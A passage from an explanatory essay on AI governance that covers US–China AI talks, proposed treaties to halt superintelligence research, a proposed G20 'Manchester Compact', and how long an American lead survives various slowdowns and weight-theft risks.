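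Timing is also a problem, because Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, before the year the two countries sign in his scenario. He and his colleagues think something like Plan A has a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo still expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if it does. They recommend it because they think every alternative is worse.

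*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter deal, also led by the United States and China. It would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, while leaving current AI applications in use. Inspectors would have fewer judgements to make because there would be less research. But countries would have to keep the ban until somebody found a safe way forward, and *Executive summary* notes that the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted only about thirty years.

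### What governments have agreed so far

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he didn't specify any. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

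The most specific claim about the talks came from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released afterward. Nobody has reported a limit on the pace of AI development or a way for either country to check on the other.

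On 30 November Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, said the country would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. China and the United States both belong to the G20, so the compact could include both main rivals. So far it is a proposal with no signatories, and none of its four subjects is a limit on the pace of AI development.

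These talks could still be useful if officials use them to prepare for a stronger deal. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Verification hardware would take years to build and install, so countries that wait for a crisis will have no way to check a deal when they most want one.

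### What a lead of a few months can pay for

Until there is a deal, the United States can slow down only as much as its lead allows, as Amodei said of democracies in general. Some rules use up far more of that lead than others. If developers keep training in the meantime, an extra month of testing before each release uses up about a month of lead in total, because every release is delayed by the same month. Halving the pace of development uses up half a month of lead every month, so a three-month lead would be gone in six months and a seven-month lead in fourteen.

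If the United States slowed down, China would probably slow somewhat too. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress. If half of Chinese progress depends on it, halving the American pace would cut the Chinese pace by a quarter, and a three-month American lead would last a year. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

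The objection about China is therefore weak against disclosure, liability and short tests, which delay development by weeks at most. It is much stronger against limits on computing power, though the safety-case regime of Lifland and colleagues is meant to keep the United States ahead. The objection is very hard to answer if one country halts alone for a long time, so people who want a halt need an international agreement.

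Anthropic has shown how a developer can use a lead to make people safer. In the spring of 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks, only to trusted defenders. Within about five months, GLM-5.3 gave attackers similar abilities, but by then the defenders had found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. Some repairs still hadn't reached users. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 studied such repairs and broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

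All of this depends on keeping the models from being stolen. A thief who copied an American developer's best weights could erase a seven-month lead in a day, and would gain even more from an unreleased model. The Institute for Progress recommends that defence and intelligence agencies help to agree guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. This would take staff and money from developers, but it is the only kind of restraint that lengthens the lead. It is also in tension with Plan A, under which companies would publish methods they now try to keep secret. However, a government could protect its models now and open up its research later, in exchange for a deal it can verify.

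How much of the lead to give up depends on how bad it would be to lose it. Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points but raise the chance that China gets to superintelligence first by ten. The slowdown is worthwhile for anyone who thinks a Chinese victory would be less than half as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as human extinction should reject the slowdown but still want the chip controls and the security.
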